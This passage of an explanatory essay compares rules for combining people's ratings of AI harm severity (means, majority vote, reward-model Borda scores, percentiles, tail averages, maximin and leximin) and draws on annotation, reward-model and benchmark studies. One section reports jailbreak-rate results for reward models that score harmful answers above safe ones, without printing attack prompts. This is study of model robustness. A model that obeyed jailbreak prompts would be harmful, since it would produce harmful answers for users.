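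Who the victims are can matter as well as how many there are. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy's victims all come from one identifiable population, such as poor African Americans, while the other harms people at random. People would feel quite differently about the two policies, even though the total harm is the same.

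A defender of the mean can answer that E's 9 still counts as much as anyone else's score. This is reasonable when the task is to rank harms, because Y is moderately bad for everybody and fixing it first would help 100 people rather than mainly six. It is less convincing for a release decision, because a harm that everyone finds mild could also have a mean of 2.97.

Another reply is to keep the mean but give more weight to those who are worse off. For X to reach the threshold, each member of E would have to count about 9.5 times as much as anyone else. A smoother method is to raise every score to some power *p*, take the population-weighted mean, and then take the *p*-th root. As *p* rises, grave scores increasingly dominate the result.

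| Power *p* | Result for X | Result for Y | Feature with harm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 2.97 | 4.8 | released |
| 2 | 3.40 | 4.8 | released |
| 4 | 4.62 | 4.8 | released |
| 5 | 5.18 | 4.8 | withheld |

The reply works, but someone still has to choose *p*, and no survey of severity can show whether 4 or 5 is correct. Raising scores to a power is also the same arithmetic as rescaling them, which can reverse a ranking by means. Someone might do it because they think a 9 is far more than three times as severe as a 3, which is a claim about what the ratings mean, or because they think badly affected people deserve priority, which is a claim about justice. A decision-maker who doesn't say which claim they are making may correct for the same thing twice.

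### Majority vote

Majority vote is a cruder version of the mean. It reduces each rating to a yes or no and adopts the more common answer. If the question is whether a harm rates 5 or more, 6% of the population says yes for X and nobody does for Y, so the answer is no for both. The result would be the same whether E's members scored X at 5 or at 10, because the vote ignores how far a rating is above the cutoff.

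Majority vote is common in machine learning, where several annotators label each example and the majority label becomes the "ground truth". Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied its effect on two datasets of possibly sexist posts. In one, annotators could choose among 11 fine-grained types of sexism. Five of these, including threats, dehumanisation and support for the mistreatment of individual women, are easy to overlook and often more harmful. These five types made up 10.9% of the labels under majority vote, but 26.1% when the researchers took the label that the fewest annotators had chosen.

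Training a model can widen the gap between majority and minority labels. In the other dataset, 31.5% of the test posts were sexist by majority label and 34.3% by minority label. Pandya and colleagues trained one language model, RoBERTa, on each kind of label. The version trained on majority labels classified 28.3% of the posts as sexist, and the version trained on minority labels classified 48.6% as sexist.

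The minority label isn't a good replacement, because picking the least popular answer inherently favours rare categories, and some of those answers are mistakes. In a sample of 100 disagreements from the second dataset, Pandya and colleagues judged 69 to be valid differences of opinion and the rest to be noise.

### What chatbot training averages

Developers of chatbots usually ask annotators to choose the better of two responses rather than to score each one. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response a number. The difference between two responses' numbers predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that, under ideal conditions, this procedure ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

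When the fit is as good as possible, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate always rises with the response's number, so a response with a higher number must also have a higher actual win rate, which is its Borda score.

The Borda score is a kind of mean, but it averages people's rankings instead of their intensities. If developers asked the population in the running example which harm is worse, 94% would say Y and 6% would say X, whether E's members found X slightly worse or unbearable. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person, however many people answer, cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

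The result also depends on which responses are in the pool, much as the equal-weight mean depends on the list of groups. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response P to response Q, so P has the higher Borda score. Now add a slightly worse copy of Q. Everyone prefers Q to the copy, and 60% prefer P to both. P wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but Q wins (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%. Q now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. This matters for chatbots because they produce many near-identical answers.

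Reward models in practice do not meet the ideal conditions. Many developers first replace the annotators' labels with the majority's choice, and Halpern and colleagues note that the ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority. A real reward model also cannot set each response's score independently. In some constructed cases, a simple model with this limitation ranks a response above one that every annotator prefers to it.

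### Choosing the weights openly

A mean or majority vote over whoever happened to label the data also gives weights to people's judgments, but nobody chose those weights. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the people who build a classifier should choose them openly, by deciding who sits on a jury. The system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The builder then allocates seats, for example six to women and six to men. The system repeatedly fills the seats with annotators who match, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of those averages.

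In the running example, a jury of 12 with four seats for E and the rest divided by population share would give X a mean rating of 4.7. With five seats for E, the mean would be 5.3, above the action threshold. Allocating seats this way applies the same weighting that the reply to the dilution objection requires, but in a form people can see and dispute.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the annotators of a large existing dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The weights therefore affect decisions in practice, but the study doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The jurors are also simulated, and predictions of their judgments are probably least reliable for groups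 with few annotators in the data.

Since then, researchers have taken up the same problem for chatbots. Proposals from 2024 include models that can adopt a chosen perspective and models whose answers match the spread of views in a population. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Ali, Zhao and colleagues regard these proposals as largely theoretical. They ran a simpler test of how a model changes when developers keep, average or discard disagreement.

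The researchers collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, using a five-point scale. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed at least slightly in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combined in different ways, and used another model to score the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

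| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, and both did clearly better than majority vote. The rating scale also mattered. When Ali and colleagues reduced it from five points to three, the change was −0.225, and with two points it was −0.198. The choice of raters had a smaller effect than the choice of rule. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, about half the gap between averaging and majority vote.

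The experiment supports the mean over majority vote, but it has two weaknesses. First, the training sets probably differed in size. All raters agreed on only about 15% of the responses, so full agreement may have done poorly largely because it left little data to train on. Second, Ali and colleagues measured how much toxicity fell, not how well the model reflected its raters' views. A rule could greatly reduce toxicity and still misrepresent what most people, or a particular minority, think.

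### Averaging experts

Expert surveys also rely on means. In the MIT survey of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues in effect averaged twice, first over the probabilities each expert gave to the five severity levels and then over experts.

The first average treats the five levels as equally spaced, although the scale's descriptions suggest otherwise. A "substantial" financial loss (level 3) is $1 million to $100 million, a "severe" one is $100 million to $10 billion, and a "catastrophic" one is more than $100 billion. An expert who is certain of substantial harm and an expert who sees an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm both produce a mean of 3, although the second view is far more alarming.

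The second average hides disagreement between experts. The 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities could come from experts who all said about 20%, or from a panel in which half said 43% and half said zero. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't show which, because it measures the uncertainty in the average rather than the range of opinion. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

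MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey for a general audience, highlights the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In the full paper, Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line descriptive and warn that small changes to the scale's wording could move some risks across it.

A mean also reflects only the views of the people surveyed. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They rated only risks in their own areas, and may be unusually worried about them. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America. The experts judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to these risks, but the survey did not sample either group's views on how severe the harms would be.

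## Medians, percentiles and averages of the worst tail

A mean uses everyone's score, whereas a percentile rule ranks the scores from mildest to most severe and returns one person's score, the one at a chosen position. In the running example, the median for harm X is 3, the 90th percentile is 4 and the 95th is 9.

A percentile rule combined with an action threshold works like a vote with a quota. The 90th percentile reaches the threshold of 5 when more than 10% of people rate the harm at 5 or higher. The quota is more than 5% for the 95th percentile and more than half for the median, which makes the median rule a majority vote. Six percent of the population rates X at 5 or higher, so X reaches the threshold under the 95th percentile but not under the other two rules.

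### Resistance to exaggeration

Suppose the members of group E want to stop both features, whatever the harms, and rate X and Y at 10. The population-weighted mean for X barely moves, but the mean for Y rises from 4.8 to 5.11. This is above the action threshold, so group E, with 6% of the population, has blocked a feature whose harm nobody honestly rates above 4.8. The medians are still 3 for X and 4.8 for Y.

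A rater who is already above the median cannot raise it by rating higher, because the median depends only on how many people are on each side of it. Exaggerating downwards fails for the same reason. If A's members cut their rating of X from 2 to 0, the mean falls to 2.01 and the median stays at 3. Balinski and Laraki (2007) recall in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* that Galton had this in mind and did not want to give "cranks" power in proportion to their crankiness.

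Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules have this property when raters have single-peaked preferences. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, defines these as preferences where each person has one favourite result and, of any two results on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. For example, someone who thinks X deserves a 4 would rather see a combined score of 5 than 6, and 3 than 2.

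Moulin considered rules that ask people only for their favourite result. He required that the rule treat everyone alike, that it never return a result when everyone would prefer another, and that nobody ever gain by misreporting. All such rules have the same form. With *n* raters, the decision-maker fixes *n* − 1 extra ballots in advance, adds them to the real ones and takes the median of all 2*n* − 1 numbers. Here are some examples with five raters, whose scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9:

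| Fixed ballots | All nine numbers in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 3, **3**, 4, 9, 10, 10 | 3, the ordinary median |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 2, 3, 3, **4**, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 4, the 80th percentile |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 3, 3, 4, **9**, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9, the maximum |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 3, 4, **5**, 5, 5, 5, 9 | 5, which no rater gave |

If all the fixed ballots are at the ends of the scale, the result is always the rating at a particular position when people's ratings are put in order. Economists call these rules "positional dictators", a term that Saporiti (2006) uses in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*. Moulin's family of rules does not include the mean.

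Balinski and Laraki built a practical method on the median, called majority judgment. Judges grade each candidate in words, and the median grade is the result. To break a tie, they remove one median grade from each tied candidate and compare the medians again. The method was tried at a 2006 wine competition near Bordeaux, where 60 judges in small juries graded 1,247 wines from "Excellent" to "Mediocre". Balinski and Laraki also counted how many people can influence a result. The numbers below are for 100 people who all give different ratings, none of them at the ends of the scale.

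| Rule | People who could raise the result by changing their rating | People who could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 51 |
| 90th percentile | 90 | 11 |
| 95th percentile | 95 | 6 |
| Maximum | 100 | 1 |

If preferences are single-peaked, the 95 people who could raise the 95th percentile don't want to, because nearly all of them already find it too high. But people with another motive may want to raise it. When E's members rate Y at 10 to stop the feature, the 95th percentile of Y rises from 4.8 to 10, far more than the mean does. High percentiles are therefore a poor choice if the main worry is that a determined minority will inflate its ratings, but a better one if the worry is that raters will play harms down, for instance because they work for the developer.

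Raters with good intentions can also misreport. Suppose D's members, who rate X at 4, believe that a harm of 4 is bad enough to withhold a feature. The official threshold is 5, so they report 6. The 90th percentile rises from 4 to 6, and the feature is withheld. D's members agree with the decision-maker about how severe the harm is but not about where the threshold should be, and Moulin's theorem doesn't cover that disagreement.

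Raters can also gain by exaggerating when they care about which of two harms ranks as worse. For example, if harm P has a median of 5 and harm Q a median of 6, a rater who gives P a 4 and Q a 3 may lift P's median by raising that 4 to 10. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule in their framework prevents this entirely, but percentile rules limit it because a rater who can push P up cannot also push Q down.

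### What a percentile leaves out

The 90th percentile of X is 4 whether E's members rate the harm at 4, 9 or 10. In effect, the rule discards the highest tenth of the ratings and takes the maximum of the rest. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, criticizes the median on these grounds, arguing that choosing the candidate with the best median protects the worst-off member of one half of the population and neglects the other half.

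In one of his examples, 101 voters grade two candidates, A and B, from 0 to 20. Fifty voters give A 20 and B 11, another 50 give A 9 and B 0, and the last voter gives A 9 and B 10. B wins with a median of 10 to A's 9, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A by nine points each.

*Selecting medical research data platforms for translational biomedical research* shows a milder version of this in practice. It compares several ways of combining the priorities of five partner institutions, and finds that the median gave less weight to features that only one partner cared strongly about. The mean still led to very similar rankings, because the partners mostly agreed.

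The second weakness is that percentiles can jump, as the score for X does between the 94th and the 95th person. The 95th percentile depends on whether E makes up more than 5% of the sample. If a survey draws 100 people at random from this population, it will include five or fewer members of E about 44% of the time, and the 95th percentile will then be 4 instead of 9. With 1,000 people, this still happens about 10% of the time. Real ratings would be more spread out, which would make the jump smaller, but on a five-point form the result still moves a whole point at a time.

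Moulin's fixed ballots can reduce the jumps. Suppose 51 of 100 people rate a harm at 2 and 49 rate it at 9. The median is 2, but if two people change sides, it becomes 9. Now add 99 fixed ballots, spread evenly from 0.1 to 9.9. The median of all 199 numbers is 4.9 before the two people change sides and 5.1 afterwards, and raters with single-peaked preferences still cannot gain by exaggerating. This rule violates one of Balinski and Laraki's conditions, that the result must rise if every judge gives a higher grade. *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions* argues more generally that relaxing this condition allows exaggeration-proof rules to deal better with a polarized electorate. The drawback is that the result, unlike an ordinary percentile, depends on how the scale is numbered, because ballots spaced evenly on one scale can be spaced unevenly on another.

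### Choosing the percentile

Because a percentile with a threshold is a quota, choosing the percentile means deciding how large a minority must be before its ratings alone can trigger action. That is a question about fairness, which can't be answered from survey data. A decision-maker who does not want to overlook a group that makes up 6% of the population needs a percentile above the 94th. For a group that makes up 1%, the percentile must be above the 99th, and in a survey of 100 people the decision then depends on the single most severe rating. For very small groups, it is probably better to survey them separately and use their group scores.

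Conventions from other fields may not suit severity judgments, which are opinions that people can exaggerate. Radiation protection, for example, uses the 95th percentile of doses, which are physical quantities.

Whoever chooses the percentile should do so before seeing the ratings, because anyone who already knows the score at each percentile is in effect choosing the decision. A team that wants to release a feature has a reason to prefer a low percentile, and a group campaigning against the release has a reason to prefer a high one. A regulator or review board with no stake in the release seems better placed to choose, as long as it states which minorities its choice could leave out.

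### The tail average

A tail average takes account of how grave the worst ratings are. It is the average score among the stated share of people who rate the harm worst. For X, the worst tenth consists of everyone in E and four of the nine people in D:

(0.06 × 9 + 0.04 × 4) / 0.10 = 7.0.

This is above the action threshold, so the feature is withheld, whereas it passes under the 90th percentile.

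*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses a slightly different definition: the average of all scores at or above the percentile. For X, this would include all of D and give 6.0. The two definitions give different results only when scores tie at the percentile, which is common on a form with few possible answers.

| Share of people in the tail | Tail average for X | Tail average for Y | Feature with harm X |
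|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 4.8 | withheld |
| 10% | 7.0 | 4.8 | withheld |
| 20% | 5.25 | 4.8 | withheld |
| 25% | 4.8 | 4.8 | released |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4.8 | released |
| 100% (the mean) | 2.97 | 4.8 | released |

The tail average also changes gradually. If E shrank from 6% to 5% of the population and D grew to 10%, the average of the worst tenth would fall from 7.0 to 6.5, while the 95th percentile would drop from 9 to 4.

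But the tail average doesn't resist exaggeration. If E's members rate both harms at 10, the average of the worst tenth rises from 7.0 to 7.6 for X and from 4.8 to 7.92 for Y, while the mean for Y rises only to 5.11. A more sophisticated formula would not solve this problem, because any rule that responds to how far E's ratings are above the result gives E's members a reason to inflate them.

The tail average also requires more comparability than the mean or a percentile, because levels must be comparable to determine who belongs in the tail, and differences must be comparable to average their scores. With a tail of 30%, X scores 4.5 and ranks below Y. If severity doubles with each point, X scores 111 and Y scores 27.9, which reverses the ranking.

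### Rules between the mean and the maximum

A tail average becomes the mean when the tail includes everyone and approaches the maximum as the tail shrinks. Other rules cover the same range without a cutoff. One is the power formula that served as a reply to the dilution objection. Another, which Abhishek and colleagues use, is called log-sum-exp. With weights *w* that add up to 1, it is

result = τ × ln(w₁ × exp(s₁/τ) + … + wₖ × exp(sₖ/τ)),

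where τ is a positive number that the decision-maker chooses.

When τ is very large, each *s*/τ is close to zero, so exp(*s*/τ) is approximately 1 + *s*/τ and the sum is about 1 + mean/τ. The logarithm of the sum is then about mean/τ, and multiplying by τ gives the mean. When τ is close to zero, the term with the highest score is so much larger than the others that they hardly affect the sum. The result is then about the highest score plus τ × ln(*w*), where *w* is the weight of that term, and τ × ln(*w*) goes to zero as τ does.

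| τ | Result for X | Result for Y |
|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 2.97 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6.22 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.59 | 4.8 |
| towards 0 | 9 | 4.8 |

Abhishek and colleagues set τ to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 2 on the scale used here. They also tried 0.15 and 0.25, and their ranking of language models stayed the same. In the running example, however, the result for X goes from 5.10 to 3.99 over that range, which changes both the release decision and which harm ranks as worse. Like the percentile, τ needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result.

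### Tests on language models

Researchers have applied these rules to the scoring models used in chatbot training. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, instead of a single number, to represent disagreement in the human feedback. They could then judge a response by a low percentile of its predicted approval scores, which corresponds to a high percentile of severity.

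In their data, half of the comparisons rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones, but the model had no labels showing which was which. The researchers then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. With ordinary single scores, the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts (the jailbreak rate). On harmless test cases, its scores matched people's judgments of which answer was more helpful 68.2% of the time (the helpfulness accuracy).

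In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) later ran the same test with two methods that produce a set of scoring models instead of a range from one model. They used the 10th percentile across the set, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues had used the 1st percentile of each range.

| Method | Jailbreak rate without and with the low percentile | Helpfulness accuracy without and with it |
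|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, categorical prediction | 32.1%, 13.4% | 66.2%, 66.2% |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, bell curve | 30.5%, 20.3% | 68.4%, 66.4% |
| Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, their own method | 17.6%, 15.0% | 66.1%, 65.7% |
| Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, Bayesian REx | 28.3%, 27.8% | 67.5%, 50.4% |

The categorical model, which assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, did best with the low percentile. Its jailbreak rate was about half that of ordinary scoring, and its accuracy was only two points lower. But the last row shows that a low percentile does not help by itself. With Bayesian REx, an older method, it hardly reduced jailbreaks and lowered accuracy to the level of a coin toss. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the method failing to capture the real spread of opinion.

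These results are now mostly of historical interest. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and both papers tested scoring models rather than finished chatbots. The experiments also don't show that low percentiles protect minorities, because the disagreement in the data was between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people. Work on the general idea continues in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026), which predicts the spread of drivers' route preferences in simulated ridesharing and assigns drivers to riders to minimize a tail average of costs.

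*SHARP* uses the tail average to compare finished models. Abhishek and colleagues gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models and scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. They ranked the models by average score on the worst 5% of prompts. Because this tail consists of prompts rather than people, the average measures how badly a model fails on its worst prompts, not how a minority of raters sees it.

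Ranking the models by tail average gave almost the same order as ranking them by mean, with only two neighbours swapped. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower tail average (3.50 against 3.78). Even this swap may be noise, since about a fifth of all pairs of models, mostly close neighbours, were statistically indistinguishable by tail average. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the published tail averages differ by at most 13%, although Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. One likely reason the tail averages differ so little is that the scores are on a logarithmic scale that stretches out grave failures, so the mean already gives them extra weight.

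The scores also come from three AI judges, whose ratings Abhishek and colleagues did not check against human ratings. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models being compared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest on both measures. Leaving out any one judge changed the ranking little or not at all, but this check would not detect a bias shared by all three.

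## The maximum: letting the worst-affected group decide

The maximum rule takes the highest group score, whatever that group's size. Harm X would get a 9 whether group E made up 1% or 40% of the population.

If two harms have the same highest score, leximin compares their second-highest scores, then their third-highest, and so on until the scores differ. For example, a harm that E rates at 9 and D at 8 is worse than X, which D rates at 4, whatever scores the other groups give. The tie-breaker affects rankings but not release decisions, which depend only on the highest score.

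Evaluators of clinical AI also take maximums, but across types of harm rather than groups of people. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) scores chatbots' answers to patients for six kinds of risky language, such as dosage instructions and overconfident claims. An answer's overall risk is the highest of its six severity scores. Doshi uses the maximum because severity scores only rank harms, so they can't be added up. The moral arguments for protecting the worst-off don't apply here, since all six harms would happen to the same patient.

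### Rawls's maximin and Harsanyi's objection

The maximum rule is the severity-scale version of maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls made this principle central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Just institutions are those that rational people would agree on if they did not know their own social position, interests or talents.
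2. Rational people in this state of ignorance judge each option by the worst position they could end up in.
3. They therefore judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares.

Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment himself, so he accepts the starting point but disputes the claim about what is rational. Suppose someone in New York can choose between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin must refuse it, however unlikely a crash is. For the same reason, they could never cross a street. In the running example, a follower of maximin judges harm X as if they were certain to be in group E, although the chance of that is only 6%.

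*Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty, and defends the standard without relying on the rule. If that defence works, the Chicago example doesn't count against maximin as a standard of fairness.

Rawls later relied on an idea of reciprocity, which Otsuka (2025) examines in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. This idea takes equal shares of income and wealth as the starting point and requires that the better-off not gain at the expense of those who have less. A feature with harm X does not necessarily violate this requirement when groups A to D get most of the benefit and E gets most of the harm, because Rawls's principle is about how people fare overall. If E's members are prosperous in other respects, they can be the worst-affected by a feature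 without being the worst-off in society.

Harsanyi also gives a counterexample to maximin. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life from the drug. Maximin requires giving it to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient would gain far more.

Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it does not tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi found this defence inept, because the doctor example works just as well for a health policy affecting several hundred thousand people. Either way, Rawls's theory gives only weak support to the maximum rule here, because releasing one AI feature seems closer to the doctor's decision than to designing a society's basic institutions.

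Harsanyi conceded that maximin can be a useful approximation, because it usually leads to much the same policies as maximizing average well-being and depends less on detailed comparisons between people.

### Hammond's axiom and a hard case

The economist Peter Hammond derived leximin in another way in the 1970s. Suppose the choice between two options affects only two people, and one person is worse off than the other under both options. According to Hammond's equity axiom, the option that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good as the other. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom, treats everyone alike, follows unanimous judgments and ranks any two options using only people's evaluations of those two options.

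The axiom sounds modest, but it has drastic consequences. Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a product that is already in use and can't be withdrawn:

| Group | Severity of version P | Severity of version Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8.8 |
| B | 3 | 8.8 |
| C | 3 | 8.8 |
| D | 4 | 8.8 |
| E | 9 | 8.9 |
| Population-weighted mean | 2.97 | 8.81 |
| Maximum | 9 | 8.9 |

The maximum rule favours Q, which improves E's score by 0.1 points but makes the product almost as bad for everyone else as it is for E. If each group counts as one person, Hammond's axiom implies in four steps that Q is at least as good as P. The first step lowers E's score from 9 to 8.975 and raises A's from 2 to 8.8. E is still worse off than A, so the axiom implies that the new situation is at least as good as P. Three similar steps raise B, C and D to 8.8 and lower E to 8.9, which gives Q.

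Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* illustrates the tie-breaker with a similar case on a scale where high numbers are good. Leximin ranks well-being levels of 6, 6 and 2 above 55, 5 and 2, so one person loses 49 points so that another can gain one.

A defender of the maximum could reply that if we can compare levels of severity between groups but not differences, nobody can know that A's loss of 6.8 points is larger than E's gain of 0.1. This is consistent, but hard to believe when A goes from finding a harm minor to finding it nearly as grave as E does. Most release decisions don't raise this problem, because the developer can withhold both versions. It matters when the developer has to choose one of several harmful options, or ranks harms to decide which to fix first.

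### The strongest individual complaint

Another argument for listening to a small group comes from contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in an essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Applied to harms, it runs roughly like this:

1. A decision must be justifiable to each affected person separately.
2. Small losses to many people do not add up to one large complaint, because no single person bears the total.
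3. The best option is therefore the one to which the strongest individual complaint is weakest.

This answers the dilution objection to the mean, because a grave harm to six people does not become less serious when 94 others are barely affected. But it isn't an argument for the maximum rule. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, points out that the strength of a claim depends on how much a person stands to gain as well as on how badly off they would otherwise be. The strongest claim may therefore belong to someone who is not the worst-off. In the hard case, each member of A would lose 6.8 points under Q, and each member of E would lose 0.1 under P. The members of A surely have the stronger claim, so the developer should choose P.

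A complaint-based rule also has to account for what people might lose if a developer withholds the feature with harm X, which severity scores don't measure. A translation feature, for example, might be the only way some patients can talk to their doctor. Their complaint against withholding it could be as strong as E's complaint against releasing it.

### Letting numbers count for some harms

Voorhoeve defends a compromise called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which adds up people's claims, weighted by their strength, but counts a claim only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. For example, Voorhoeve holds that when a health service must choose, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one young adult's life, but preventing mild headaches cannot, however many there are.

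Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is strong enough to count against another by asking what a person could permissibly do when choosing between themselves and a stranger. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own resources to prevent it, even if those resources could save a stranger's life, but someone about to get a headache may not. Voorhoeve therefore counts paraplegia, but not a headache, against a death.

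Voorhoeve gives no cutoff for severity scores, but suppose a claim counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest one. Also suppose a developer can fix only one of two harms. The first affects only the six members of E, at a severity of 9, and the second affects only the remaining 94 people.

| Rule | Which harm to fix if the 94 suffer a 1 | Which harm to fix if the 94 suffer a 5 |
|---|---|---|
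| Population-weighted mean | the harm to the 94 | the harm to the 94 |
| Aggregate Relevant Claims | the harm to E | the harm to the 94 |
| Maximum rule | the harm to E | the harm to E |

This pattern matches many people's intuitions. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9% thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% thought neither could, as maximin implies, and only 4.1% thought both could. Voorhoeve concedes that the sample is unrepresentative. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* surveyed a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom and found that 44% did not always give priority to the more severely burdened, which surprised the researchers. Support for protecting the worst-off may be weaker among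 the public than among philosophers.

Critics object that under this view, adding a new option can change which of two others takes priority, because it may bring a stronger claim that makes weaker ones irrelevant. Voorhoeve defends the view against this objection. Such changes would still be awkward in a severity ranking, where adding one grave harm could change the order of the others.

### When a rating shows how badly someone fares

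All these arguments are about how people fare, but a severity rating is an opinion. It is most informative when the raters have experienced the harm or know its effects well. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a demographic group are typically well placed to judge whether a statement harms that group. They are the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience.

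Harsanyi makes a similar point about steelworkers, who know their own economic interests better than a distant, benevolent millionaire does. But he adds that people who press their own interests may be very biased judges of the public interest. A group's experience is therefore a good reason to trust its rating of a harm, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether a feature's benefits justify that harm.

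Experience can also lower ratings. Homan and colleagues cite an earlier study of social media posts in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to rate a post as toxic. They may have learned to tell serious abuse from trivial abuse, or just got used to it. If they got used to it, the maximum rule would leave them out, because it uses only the highest score.

### Which group is the worst-affected?

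"The worst-affected group" can mean the group that rates the harm highest, the group the harm targets, or the group that suffers most from it. For the chatbot conversation about lynching, Black raters fit all three descriptions reasonably well. But suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a religious minority. Members of that minority rate the harm at 5, while older people of another faith rate it at 7. The maximum rule then uses the older people's score, although the joke isn't about them.

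Some harms have no intended target. For example, a moderation filter might misclassify posts written in a dialect and delete them. The dialect's speakers may rate this problem as minor because they don't know why their posts disappear. Children are the targets of some of the worst content, but they usually can't serve as raters.

The moral arguments for the maximum concern the group that suffers most. For insults and stereotypes, the targeted group's rating is probably the best evidence of that suffering. For financial or physical harms, measured losses may be better evidence than anyone's rating, and some risk regulators cap the estimated risk that the most exposed person faces. Using the highest rating from any group avoids having to decide who is affected, but it can give the decision to people who suffer nothing.

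Few of the raters may belong to the group that a comment targets, so Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict that group's ratings. One language model identified which groups a comment targeted, and another predicted how individual annotators would rate its offensiveness from 0 to 4, based on their demographic traits and survey answers about their online experiences. The system then predicted the ratings of annotators who belonged to the targeted groups.

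| Quantity predicted | Average error without annotator information | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings by members of the targeted group | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating of those members | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ratings when they found the comment at least somewhat offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Predictions of the group's average rating improved by 22%, but the remaining error of 0.59 is still about 15% of the scale. That equals about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, enough to move many harms across an action threshold. The error is larger for comments that the targeted group found offensive, which are the cases that matter most. The system also has to identify the right group. In a check of 100 comments, its answer was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

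Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such predictions to find comments that need more ratings from a particular community, not as a substitute for asking its members. They also note that the approach may fail where a group faces serious persecution, because its members may not be able to identify themselves safely, and the system can't learn their views without collecting them.

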